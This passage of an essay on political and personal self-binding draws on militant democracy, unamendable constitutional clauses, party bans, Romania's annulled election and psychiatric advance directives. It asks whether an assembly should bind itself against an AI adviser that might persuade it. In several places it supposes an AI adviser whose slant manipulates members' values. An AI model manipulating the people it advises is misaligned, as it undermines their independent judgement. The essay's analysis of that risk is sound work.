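Waldron doubts that judges can play the part of Ulysses' crew, and he thinks delay is enough to protect a democracy from passing panics. As Kis reports his argument, outbreaks of mass hysteria are short, so a delaying procedure can deal with them while leaving the majority in charge. Such outbreaks therefore cannot justify putting basic principles beyond the majority's reach. Waldron adds that a constitution's drafters and a later majority simply disagree, and that there is no reason to treat the drafters' view as the people's real one.

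The ten-month follow-up largely supports his argument for a single episode of AI persuasion about policy. If members voted again after a year without further advice, most of the influence would be gone, and a majority that still wanted the change could make it. His argument works less well for an adviser that people consult every week, because its influence may not fade before the second vote. The members could try to let it fade by taking a long break from advice. If they can't or won't, a second majority vote would mostly reflect the same influence.

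A delay with a break from advice might still pass Kis's test, which is whether the procedure is more likely to get things right. But the follow-ups show only that the effect of persuasion shrinks, not that people decide better. A delay also protects the assembly only while the waiting rule remains in force, and a legislature can abolish such a rule, as El Salvador's did with its two-legislature rule in 2025.

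## Unamendable clauses and militant democracy

Waiting rules and high voting thresholds fail when a legislature can repeal the rule or reach the threshold. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws on its own. The constitution required two thirds for such a change, and the vote would have met even a four-fifths requirement. Intimidation explains much of the margin, since the communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers filled the building. Many later constitutions bar any majority from making certain decisions. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found unamendable clauses in 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, and in more than half of those adopted since 1989.

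### Loewenstein's argument

Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, coined the term "militant democracy" in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). He argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power, with no real ideology behind it. Its leaders stirred up emotion through constant repetition and oversimplification, and the people they moved did not see that this was calculated. In his view, the technique worked only because democracies gave these leaders free speech, the right of assembly and seats in parliament. He thought democracies had to pass laws against it, because constitutional government can appeal only to reason and so could not reply with emotional appeals of its own.

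The second part of his article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorts the laws that European democracies had already passed into 14 groups. The most drastic banned subversive parties. Others dealt with party militias, disloyal officials, or speech that vilified democratic institutions. Many targeted methods. Laws against political uniforms, for example, removed a means of advertising and intimidation without restricting opinions. Belgium outlawed by-elections that a party forced purely for publicity, after the fascist leader Léon Degrelle had made a deputy from his own party resign to cause one.

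Loewenstein anticipated the objection that governments cannot suppress ideas. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the socialists came back. He replied that socialism was an idea while fascism was only a technique, and that no technique is irresistible once people recognise it. This reply works only if somebody can tell an idea from a technique, but the assembly has no reliable way to tell persuasion from moral learning.

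Loewenstein's article also contains reasons for caution. Czechoslovakia had dissolved its German Nazi party, but the party that replaced it won more votes than any other in 1935. Loewenstein ended by recommending a "disciplined", even "authoritarian", democracy, and named Estonia among the countries moving towards it. Estonia's leader, Konstantin Päts, had already banned all political parties.

### What no German majority may change

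The political theorist Benjamin Schupmann argues that militant democracy has three connected features: unamendable rules, limits on political rights and a constitutional court with the final word. West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has all three.

Two thirds of each legislative chamber can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which power comes from the people and the law binds the government.

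If parliament passes an amendment that may violate these principles, the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag (the lower house) can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review it. Citizens can also bring a complaint if the amendment affects their rights. The court can declare the amendment void but has never done so. It came closest in 1970, when three of eight judges wanted to strike down an amendment that allowed secret wiretapping without court review. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment on bugging people's homes, but interpreted it so narrowly that much of the law based on it was unconstitutional.

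This record is hard to interpret because the clause may have stopped politicians from proposing worse amendments, or there may have been no majority for any. The clause's protections also reflect what its drafters feared in 1949. In 2002, Germany added a duty to protect animals to Article 20a of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) does not cover that article. Two thirds of parliament could therefore remove the duty, though they could not abolish the federal states.

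### How the court bans a party

Under Article 21, only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the states) or the federal government can apply for a party ban, and only the Constitutional Court can impose one. The judges first decide whether the application justifies a hearing. The authorities must have withdrawn any informants from the party's leadership. An attempt to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) failed in 2003 because they had not done so. At least six of the eight judges must agree to a ban.

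The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), which ended a second attempt to ban the NPD, explains the test in detail. The party's aims, or its supporters' behaviour, must be directed against the "free democratic basic order", which consists of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. This order is narrower than what Article 79(3) protects, so a party may campaign for a monarchy even though no amendment could introduce one. The party must also be working systematically towards its aims, and there must be weighty evidence that it could succeed. If a party meets these conditions, the court must dissolve it and cannot choose a milder measure.

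The judges reasoned that the Basic Law does not guarantee anyone the freedom to abolish the conditions for freedom. A ban is preventive, so the court need not wait for a concrete danger. But the judges called it a "double-edged" weapon, because it interferes with the open contest of opinions that democracy relies on.

The requirement that a party be able to succeed was new. When the court banned the Communist Party (KPD) in 1956, it held that a party could be unconstitutional even with no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. The court expressly abandoned that standard in the later ruling, according to its summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017).

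| | KPD, 1956 | NPD, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims against the basic order | Yes | Yes |
| Last federal election result | 2.2% (1953) | 1.3% (2013) |
| Did the party need a chance of success? | No | Yes |
| Result | Banned | Not banned |

The judges had no doubt that the NPD wanted an ethnically defined state that would deprive minorities of most of their rights. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, had never kept a lasting place in a state parliament, and could find no coalition partners. The judges found it dominant only in the tiny village of Jamel. The KPD had been almost as weak at the polls, so it might well have survived the later test.

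The change makes it harder to silence a harmless fringe, but it also means that a party can be banned only once it has enough support to be dangerous, and by then a ban takes away the choice of many voters. Germany has since added a milder measure for weak parties. In 2017 parliament amended the Basic Law so that the court could exclude parties with such aims from public funding, and in 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years.

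The debate about banning Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election, shows how awkward this can be. By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that pressure was growing because the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund might soon become premier of Saxony-Anhalt, the first from his party to lead a state. Gaugele's *AfD-Regierungschef?* (2026) reports that Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig wanted a ban examined systematically. The country's interior ministers were discussing a joint working group on the question (Märkische Oderzeitung, *Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe soll AfD-Verbot prüfen*, 2026).

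More than 1,000 jurists had already called for immediate proceedings, arguing that the AfD's policies violate human dignity and democracy (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). Defence Minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, also favoured proceedings but did not expect a ban on the whole party (n-tv, *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

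The AfD may soon lead a state government, so it can hardly escape a ban the way the NPD did. A case would probably depend on the AfD's aims and on which members' statements count as the party's own. Under the 2017 test, a party's popularity makes a ban easier to justify, although popularity is usually a reason for judges to defer to voters.

### India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, so judges created a limit on amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament can amend any article but cannot alter the constitution's "basic structure". Justice H. R. Khanna, whose opinion was decisive, argued that to amend a constitution is to change it while leaving the old one recognisable. The idea owed something to the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had asked in a 1965 lecture in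 India whether an amendment could lawfully restore the rule of a Mughal emperor.

The doctrine was tested after a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice in 1975. Her government declared an emergency and jailed opposition leaders, and Parliament then amended the constitution to put her election beyond the courts' reach. The Supreme Court upheld her election but used the doctrine to strike down that part of the amendment. This is better evidence that such limits can hold than Germany's untested clause, because a large majority tried to exceed the limit and judges stopped it. However, the doctrine covered only amendments, and in 1976 the same court deferred to the government by ruling that people detained during the emergency could not challenge their imprisonment.

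Critics object that the judges have no list of what belongs to the basic structure, so they decide what the limits are after an amendment has crossed them. The difficulty was plain in 2015, when India's Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians a say in choosing judges, though hardly anyone in Parliament had voted against it. The court said it was protecting judicial independence, but the ruling also preserved the judges' control over their own appointments.

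An assembly could give its guardian similar freedom by telling it to protect "the core of our values". That would cover dangers members had not foreseen, such as a new way of altering wild species. But nobody would know in advance which decisions were bound, and Waldron's objection that judges are unlike oarsmen would apply in full.

### Romania's annulled election

The closest case to a court protecting voters from persuasion is in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president released intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu involving thousands of accounts. On 6 December, after second-round voting had begun abroad, the court unanimously annulled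 the whole election.

The court held that the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence had distorted voters' choices and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It also cited campaign finance, because Georgescu had declared no spending. The judges objected to how the campaign had reached voters, so they did not need to show that Georgescu's views were unacceptable or that his supporters were insincere. The bans on political uniforms that Loewenstein described had similarly dealt with methods.

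The decision's weakness is that nobody measured how many votes the campaign had moved. Georgescu finished about 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the Georgescu voters won over by the campaign would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have needed to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the second round. That is possible, but the court did not try to establish whether it happened. It would answer that an unfair process justifies annulment, whatever the effect. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on secret intelligence alone, since nobody can check it.

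The authorities then barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. His ally George Simion won the first round with about 41%, but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, who got 53.6%. Annulling the vote did not remove the views behind it, and anger at the annulment may have strengthened them.

### A majority with no hostile aims

Banning a party depends on identifying an organisation that wants to destroy something the constitution protects. The 150 members who came to want the wildlife programme are very different from such an organisation.

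| Question in a party ban | NPD | The 150 members | The adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have hostile aims? | Yes, in its programme | No, they sincerely want to help animals | Perhaps only a slant nobody intended |
| Does it act systematically? | Yes | They argue and vote, as members should | Yes, if every conversation has the same slant |
| Could it succeed? | No | Yes, with three quarters of the votes | Yes, through the members |
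| What could a court dissolve? | The party | Only the assembly itself | The arrangement to use it |

Treating the members as enemies of the assembly would punish them for doing what it asked of them. Militant measures make more sense against the adviser. The assembly could refuse advisers whose instructions it has not seen, ban advisers from tailoring arguments to individual members, or suspend one that fails an audit. Such rules would resemble the laws on uniforms and militias. They would not be enough, since disclosing a chatbot's instructions only halved its effect. Loewenstein's model also assumes that someone is deliberately directing the threat, and there may be no such person behind an adviser.

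An unamendable clause does not require anyone to identify an enemy. If the members had written "nobody may re-engineer wild species" into an unamendable charter, the charter would block the programme whether they had come to support it because an adviser manipulated them, because a bad argument misled them, or because they learned something true.

But the clause is then a total ban, which in the earlier numerical example was better than a partial binding only if a change had less than about a 44% chance of being good. A permanent clause also has to be right for people who will know much more than the people who wrote it. Members who had barely thought about how young animals die were in a poor position to estimate, for all time, the chance that a change would be good. They could be more confident about a clause against abolishing the assembly's own votes.

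### Who gets silenced, and who captures the clause

The most common objection is that these devices silence legitimate opponents. Turkey has often used them this way. In 1998 its Constitutional Court closed the Islamist Welfare Party, then the largest in parliament, because it threatened the secular state. In 2008 the same court struck down amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at university, although 411 of the 550 deputies had voted for them. The constitution made secularism unamendable, and the judges held that this ruled out a change most democracies would regard as a matter of religious freedom.

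Germany's rules on party bans answer part of this objection. Separate bodies apply for a ban and decide on it, six judges must agree, and since 2017 a party must have a real chance of success, as well as the offending views, to be banned. But these safeguards depend on an independent court, and they limit party bans more than judges' interpretation of an unamendable principle.

The legal scholar Silvia Suteu makes the deeper criticism, in *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021), that unamendable clauses often protect something other than democracy, such as a state religion, one group's idea of the nation, or a bargain that suited the people who wrote the constitution. They are also open to abuse. American politicians tried to use one to protect slavery in 1861, and in 2015 a Honduran court set aside the clause that stopped presidents from seeking re-election. On this view,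 a clause deserves respect only if its content and origins do.

Roznai defends unamendability on democratic grounds. A legislature amends a constitution using power the people have delegated to it, and a delegate has no authority to destroy the arrangement that gave it that power. The people themselves keep the authority to make a new constitution. Article 146 of the Basic Law recognises this by letting the German people freely adopt a replacement. In 2017 the Constitutional Court left open whether a new constitution would have to respect the principles in Article 79(3), but it held that the possibility of replacement does not entitle any party to attack the existing order.

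This answers the charge that the dead rule the living, but people who cannot change one clause may replace the whole constitution and lose its other protections too. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that constitutions have had a life expectancy of about 19 years, and that those that are easier to amend tend to last longer. Their finding concerns amendment procedures as a whole, so a constitution with one or two narrow unamendable clauses and an otherwise flexible procedure might avoid the problem.

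Roznai also thinks that courts should review amendments less strictly the more the procedure resembles popular constitution-making, with wide participation and long deliberation. That is sensible when the main danger is a few politicians acting alone, but it could be a mistake when the danger is a persuasive adviser. An assembly that deliberated for a year and then put the programme to a referendum would have a strong claim to deference, but if members and voters had consulted the same adviser throughout, the long deliberation would have given the adviser more time to persuade them.

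## Psychiatric advance directives as a working case of self-binding

Psychiatric patients who sign a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, agree in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. They usually find out whether they are glad of the restraint, because they recover and can look back, whereas people who draft an unamendable clause rarely learn whether those it restrains are glad of it. Most of the patients who might want such a directive have bipolar disorder or a psychotic illness. During a manic episode, for example, someone may run up debts, damage relationships and refuse all help, then feel ashamed after recovering.

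Patients can also use a milder document, such as an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, which they can write and sign alone to record what they want in a future crisis. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient and the treatment team agree on it and both sign. Self-binding directives are also joint documents. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) identify two features that the other kinds lack. Patients can agree in advance to involuntary admission and treatment, and they cannot revoke that agreement in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

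### From drafting to release in the Netherlands

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with specific rules on self-binding directives, which date from 2008 and were revised in 2020 by a new Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care. A factsheet from the Dutch care provider Fivoor (2020) describes the procedure. The patient asks the clinician in charge of their care for a directive. The clinician checks with the institution's medical director that one would suit this patient, so that the director doesn't refuse to sign it later. A doctor then assesses the patient's mental capacity, and the procedure stops if the patient lacks it. Otherwise, the patient and clinician write the directive together and attach a treatment plan. Relatives or a patient advocate can help. The patient, the clinician and the medical director all sign the directive, and the public prosecutor receives a copy.

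In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) define mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. They add that patients must be at least 16 and that the doctor who assesses them must be independent.

The directive must describe the circumstances that trigger it, the compulsory care that staff may then give, how long that care may last and when it must stop. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), a Dutch interview study, reports a specific example from its interviews. If the patient shows manic symptoms, or reduces or stops her medication, staff are to admit her at once and start a named medicine, whether or not she agrees.

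Even so, her clinician cannot act on it alone. When the clinician believes that the circumstances have arisen and the patient refuses care, the medical director arranges for an independent psychiatrist to examine the patient. The prosecutor then applies to a court, where a judge must rule within three working days of receiving the application. Dutch law therefore divides the guardian's job, which Ulysses' crew did by themselves, among a clinician who notices the trigger, a psychiatrist who checks it, a judge who authorises treatment and a hospital that carries it out.

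A draft bill would spell out this procedure in more detail. According to its explanatory memorandum, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, the independent psychiatrist must confirm that the patient's current condition matches the circumstances in the directive. If the patient resists but cannot reasonably weigh their own interests, the directive should normally prevail. Neither the medical director nor the prosecutor may depart from it. If the patient needs different care, the director and prosecutor must use the ordinary procedure for compulsory treatment or an emergency measure.

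Compulsory care ends at the time limit or under the conditions the patient set, and the directive lapses on a date the patient chose. Patients can withdraw it earlier, but only through the procedure they used to make it, which includes the capacity assessment. Someone in the middle of a manic episode can therefore cancel the directive only after recovering.

### Weaker documents elsewhere

In England and Wales, an advance choice document informs clinicians without binding anyone. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, it is a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about admission, detention or treatment. The person must have capacity when making it, and it applies only if they later lack capacity on the matter in question. Health authorities must offer information about these documents and help people write them. Clinicians must consider them, but patients have no statutory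 right to make one (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). The Act passed in December 2025 and may take ten years to come fully into force.

A patient could use an advance choice document to ask for early admission, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would normally still have to agree that admission was necessary. German law makes advance directives binding, though patients cannot use them to set their own conditions for involuntary treatment.

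The English approach works better when circumstances change unexpectedly, because clinicians can disregard an instruction that no longer makes sense. But a patient who fears that she will later refuse treatment has no assurance that anyone will overrule her.

### What patients say, and what trials have measured

Many people with bipolar disorder say they want that assurance. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the answers of 565 people who explained their views in a British survey. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding, and 89% of the endorsers gave the same main reason, that their thinking is distorted when they are ill. Several said they become a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

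The 82% probably overstates support. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and fewer than 6% completed it. The question also began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But many respondents knew what they were endorsing, since 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained.

The 65 people who rejected the idea are just as interesting for the assembly. Of these, 26 held that their thinking when ill is still valid. One enjoys being manic, gets a lot done and makes important progress in life during episodes, and expected that no psychiatrist would believe this. That person was presumably well enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so even in psychiatry some people defend the later judgement, made during an episode, while they are calm.

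Van Melle and colleagues' study is the best source on experience of directives with legal force. They interviewed seven Dutch patients, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most patients and professionals thought the directives gave patients more control. Many valued the chance to step in before somebody came to serious harm, although the draft bill would still require the usual legal grounds for compulsory care. Reminding some patients of what they had written was enough to get them to accept treatment without force.

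Activating the directives was harder. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and she admitted it was difficult to tell when excitement became the start of mania. Another patient's sister warned the treatment team that something was wrong, but the team replied that it had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks, it was clear the sister had been right. A third patient had asked for immediate medication on admission, but the ward learned of her directive a week late.

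Courts could also be slow. Scholten and colleagues report that the whole authorisation procedure can take more than four weeks, while a patient can fall seriously ill within days. Van Melle and colleagues favour a quicker route, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. Few Dutch patients have a directive, and those who agreed to an interview may view directives more favourably than most patients do.

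The evidence is stronger for the milder documents. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, ran a randomised trial with 394 French adults who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been admitted to hospital involuntarily within the previous year. Half were offered a peer worker's help in writing an advance directive. The peer workers had personal experience of mental illness and training in supporting others. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

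Much of this effect may have come from something other than staff following the directives. At the control group's rate, about 78 people in the supported group would have had a compulsory admission, 25 more than the 53 who did. About half of the supported group (54.6%) completed a directive, but the researchers recorded only 29 people who used one in a crisis and 22 whose directive staff followed. Even if following the directive prevented a compulsory admission in all 22 cases, that would not quite explain the difference. Some cases may be missing from the records, since a third of the group missed the final interview. But it seems likely that talking to a peer worker and planning for a crisis helped, whether or not staff followed the directive.

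The French trial fits earlier research. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* (Appel, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found 25% and 23% fewer compulsory admissions. The trial and the meta-analyses looked at advance directives and crisis plans in general, so they don't show that self-binding works. Compulsory admissions may also be the wrong measure for self-binding. An ordinary directive succeeds if the patient avoids compulsion, but a self-binding directive may succeed by getting the patient into hospital against their will a week earlier. A fair test would have to compare debts, broken relationships, suicide attempts and what patients thought of their treatment once they had recovered. The evidence on self-binding directives themselves comes mainly from surveys and interviews.

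### Whether a persuaded person resembles a patient

Patients' support for self-binding makes sense because their illness comes and goes, they have experienced being both ill and well, they can judge the outcome after they recover, and people around them can often see an episode coming. An assembly that expects to be persuaded by an AI adviser has much less experience and evidence for deciding whether to bind itself.

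Because episodes recur, patients can improve their directives. One Dutch patient said she learned something each time she fell ill, and could add which medicines she liked and which she didn't. But the assembly will decide about the wildlife programme only once. It could rehearse, for instance by having the adviser argue for a randomly chosen side of a minor question and counting how many members it won over. That would show members roughly how persuadable they are, though probably not how a year of conversations about animal suffering would affect them.

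Patients who draft a directive also remember being ill, whereas at the first session no member of the assembly knows what it is like to find the case for the programme convincing. By the end of the year, the 150 who support it have held both views and can reasonably say that they understand the disagreement better than they did at the start. If experiencing both states gives a person authority, their later judgement has more authority than their earlier one. The members' best reply would be that persuasion may have distorted their memory of the earlier view, but they would need evidence for this.

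Even more usefully, patients who recover can judge the directive after seeing its consequences. Their judgement is not neutral, because they are well again, as they were when they wrote the directive, and are likely to hold the same values. But they can still decide against it, for example if the treatment turned out to be worse than the episode. Persuaded members, by contrast, may never return to their old view. If the programme goes ahead, they will probably approve of it, whether they learned something or the adviser misled them. If a guardian blocks it, they may resent the binding for the rest of their lives, but their resentment would not show that the binding was a mistake. Directives for dementia have a similar problem, because the patient does not recover and so cannot settle whose values should count.

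Outsiders can recognise an episode because its signs are mostly separate from the decision in dispute. A relative can notice that a patient has stopped taking her medicine and is becoming manic without having an opinion about whether she should be in hospital. Even then, relatives and professionals sometimes disagree, as the Dutch cases show. But a member whom the adviser has persuaded sleeps well, argues calmly and shows no sign of the persuasion except the new opinion. A guardian who treated that opinion as a symptom would be assuming that it was wrong. The observers would also need to be unaffected themselves. A patient's sister usually is, but there may be no such observer in a country where most people consult the same AI.

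### Capacity as a trigger

Capacity is supposed to determine when others may overrule a patient, but it is the part of the psychiatric model that applies least well to the assembly. Persuaded members can understand the programme, weigh its risks and explain their choice, so they would pass any ordinary capacity assessment. Scholten and colleagues hold that it would be impermissible to override a refusal by someone who has capacity, and a binding with the same condition would never take effect in the assembly.

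The rule for release would fail as well. Dutch patients can withdraw a directive only while they have capacity, so it stays in place during an episode. Members who kept their capacity throughout could withdraw the binding on the day they changed their minds, and then vote for the programme.

People's values change through experience and good argument, and nobody concludes that they have lost capacity. A guardian might still defend the test by arguing that members whose values the adviser has changed are no longer deciding by their "own fundamental values", as the definition puts it. But to know that, the guardian would first have to know whether the new values came from persuasion or moral learning.

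The assembly therefore needs a binding that applies whether or not its members have capacity. Psychiatrists and ethicists have discussed directives of this kind, which Gergel and colleagues describe as the most controversial version. Most of their respondents, including those who rejected self-binding, seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once the patient could no longer decide properly, so the 82% support they found does not show support for overruling people who can still decide properly.

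Drafters of psychiatric advance directives check that nobody is putting improper pressure on the patient, a safeguard that would transfer easily. A Dutch psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians had to monitor each other's influence over her directive. An assembly could similarly write its binding without the adviser's help and before first consulting it.

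### Binding people who can still decide

American courts have been reluctant to enforce such bindings, and until recently they tended to see them as something like selling oneself into slavery. Appel describes an 1857 New York law that let people with alcohol problems commit themselves to an asylum for a year. When a patient called Walter Baker wanted to leave early, the asylum objected, but the state's Supreme Court ordered his release. Emery Lloyd had agreed to stay for treatment under a 1929 federal narcotics law, and a court in Kentucky accepted that he had a constitutional right to leave.

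Gambling self-exclusion shows that the law can allow a milder form of self-binding for people who have decision-making capacity. A gambler asks operators to turn him away in future, even if he changes his mind. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (Long, 2025), an article about hypothetical drugs for getting over a former partner, contrasts this with advance healthcare directives. A directive governs what happens to someone who has lost capacity, while self-exclusion restricts someone who still has it.

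In Britain, for example, people can use the national scheme GAMSTOP to exclude themselves from licensed online gambling for six months, one year or five years. They cannot cancel early, and when the period ends the exclusion continues until they ask for its removal. Doing nothing therefore keeps the restriction in place, as it would if the assembly's programme needed a second vote to go ahead. The scheme's weakness is that it binds operators rather than the gambler, who can still bet with a company outside it, much as members could consult another AI during a break from the assembly's own adviser.

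Self-exclusion is probably easier to accept than Baker's year in the asylum because it takes away only one option, without confining or medicating the gambler. A ban on re-engineering wild species would similarly leave the assembly's members free to think, argue and vote about everything else. But the gambler's binding mostly affects the gambler, whereas wild animals would suffer most of the harm if the assembly's ban turned out to be mistaken.

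The reason for binding is also different. Long attributes the need for it to weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own better judgement. A diner who switches from one pizza to another has only changed her mind, while one who resolved to eat salad and orders a burger has given in to temptation. Long takes a more exact account from Heather and Segal's work on addiction. A smoker who relapses does have a reason, the immediate pleasure, but he already considered that pleasure when he decided to quit. His decision therefore rests on all of his reasons, and the relapse on only one.

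This account seems to count against binding in the assembly's case. By the end of the year, the members know how most young animals die and still remember why the programme once seemed arrogant to them. Their later judgement includes the earlier reasons and adds new ones, so it looks like the better judgement that self-exclusion is meant to protect. The earlier judgement can have priority only if the adviser has made members give some reasons much more weight than they deserve. That is possible, but we can't support it by appealing to weakness of will, because the members are doing exactly what they think is right.

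### Consent before a transforming experience

Research on brain implants gives another reason not to hold people to earlier agreements. Some volunteers in implant trials sign a form saying that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. By then, a few have come to depend on the implant and feel that it is part of them. One woman, known as Patient R, had not wanted to give up a device that predicted her epileptic seizures. She said that she had lost "a part of me" that nothing could replace.

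Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that consent like hers may have been valid at the start and still not settle whether surgeons should remove the device years later. They think its authority is in doubt if the person could not have known beforehand what living with the implant would be like, the implant has since changed her in ways that matter, and enforcing the agreement would harm her in a way she could not have fully appreciated. They do not think that every life-changing experience cancels earlier promises. An implant is special because it can become part of how someone acts, so that removing it takes away some of her ability to act.

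Much of this applies to the members. When they adopted the binding, they could not have known what they would learn over the next year, and that year changed what they care about. The harm is less similar, because a guardian who blocks the programme frustrates the members, perhaps deeply, but does not cut anything out of them or leave them less able to act in their own lives. If the ban is a mistake, the main victims are the animals, who never consented to it.

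Extending the argument to persuasion raises a bigger difficulty. The changes an implant causes in its user are usually not aimed at influencing whether she agrees to its removal. A slanted adviser, however, might change members' values in exactly the direction that makes them regret the binding. If a deep enough change were enough to cancel an earlier commitment, the most persuasive adviser could undo the binding most easily, and it would fail in the very case the members made it for.

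In Zhao and Lin's own, more careful proposal, researchers would ask participants for consent again at regular intervals, and ethics committees would keep reviewing their cases after surgery. The earlier agreement would still count but would no longer be conclusive. The assembly could likewise ask its members every three months whether they still endorsed the binding and why. If support held steady until the adviser raised a particular argument and then collapsed, people who had not used the adviser would at least know which argument to examine.

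## Irreversibility as the test of what to bind

An assembly can learn from any decision it can reverse, much as a patient can revise a self-binding directive after each episode. If its members change what schools teach and dislike the results, they can change it again, but nobody could restore wild predators after the programme had altered them. One proposal is therefore to bind only conclusions with irreversible consequences, and to let people try out everything else and correct their mistakes.

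A guardian could apply this rule without distinguishing persuasion from moral learning. The rule also reduces the drawbacks of binding, since people who had learned something could act on most of it immediately.

### Why an irreversible step should wait

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year studied decisions such as whether to clear wild land. People can postpone clearing a forest, but they can't undo it. If they will know more about the forest's value later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

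The wildlife programme is a useful two-period example. As before, a good programme gains 1 unit and a bad one loses 3, spread evenly over 100 years. This time the members think the programme is 80% likely to be good. They can approve it now or wait five years for trials on a few islands to show for certain whether it is.

If they approve it now and nobody can stop it, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20. That is above zero, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend going ahead. If they wait, they lose 5% of the gains from a good programme but avoid a bad one altogether, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

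Now suppose they could stop a bad programme after five years, having lost only 0.15. Approving it at once would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.77, slightly more than waiting.

| | Members could stop it after five years | Nobody could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Wait five years, then decide | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B₀ is the value of the second period without the project and B₁ its value with the project, the option value is

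E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The first term is the average result when people choose after learning the truth (0.76 here), and the second is the best they can expect if they choose without learning it (0.19). The difference is 0.57 here, and it can never be negative, for the same reason that free information cannot lower the expected result in Good's theorem.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if people learn something by waiting. Without the island trials, the members would approve the programme five years late and get 0.19, slightly less than the 0.20 from approving it now. The adviser in the earlier example convinces them of a good programme 90% of the time and of a bad one 60% of the time. If they spent the five years consulting it, waiting would be worth 0.34. So a binding on irreversible steps is worth much more if the members use the delay to run trials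 than to hear more arguments.

Option value may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites an estimate by Bulte and colleagues for tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions of valuation. The assembly's decision might likewise depend more on how much the members think a wild animal's life is worth than on when they vote.

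### Schools, AI rights and space

A new school curriculum is fairly easy to reverse, since the next assembly can replace it. But each child goes through school only once, and the pupils grow up to vote on whether to keep what they were taught. Trying the curriculum in a tenth of schools would leave most future voters unaffected and would not require a binding.

Some decisions in a law on AI rights would be easier to reverse than others. Legislators could repeal a ban on cruelty to AI systems with few lasting effects. A right to vote could be harder to repeal, because developers can copy AI systems in large numbers, and the new voters might soon be able to block repeal. Refusing rights could also do permanent harm if AI systems matter morally and people delete them. Storing the systems instead would allow people to grant them rights later.

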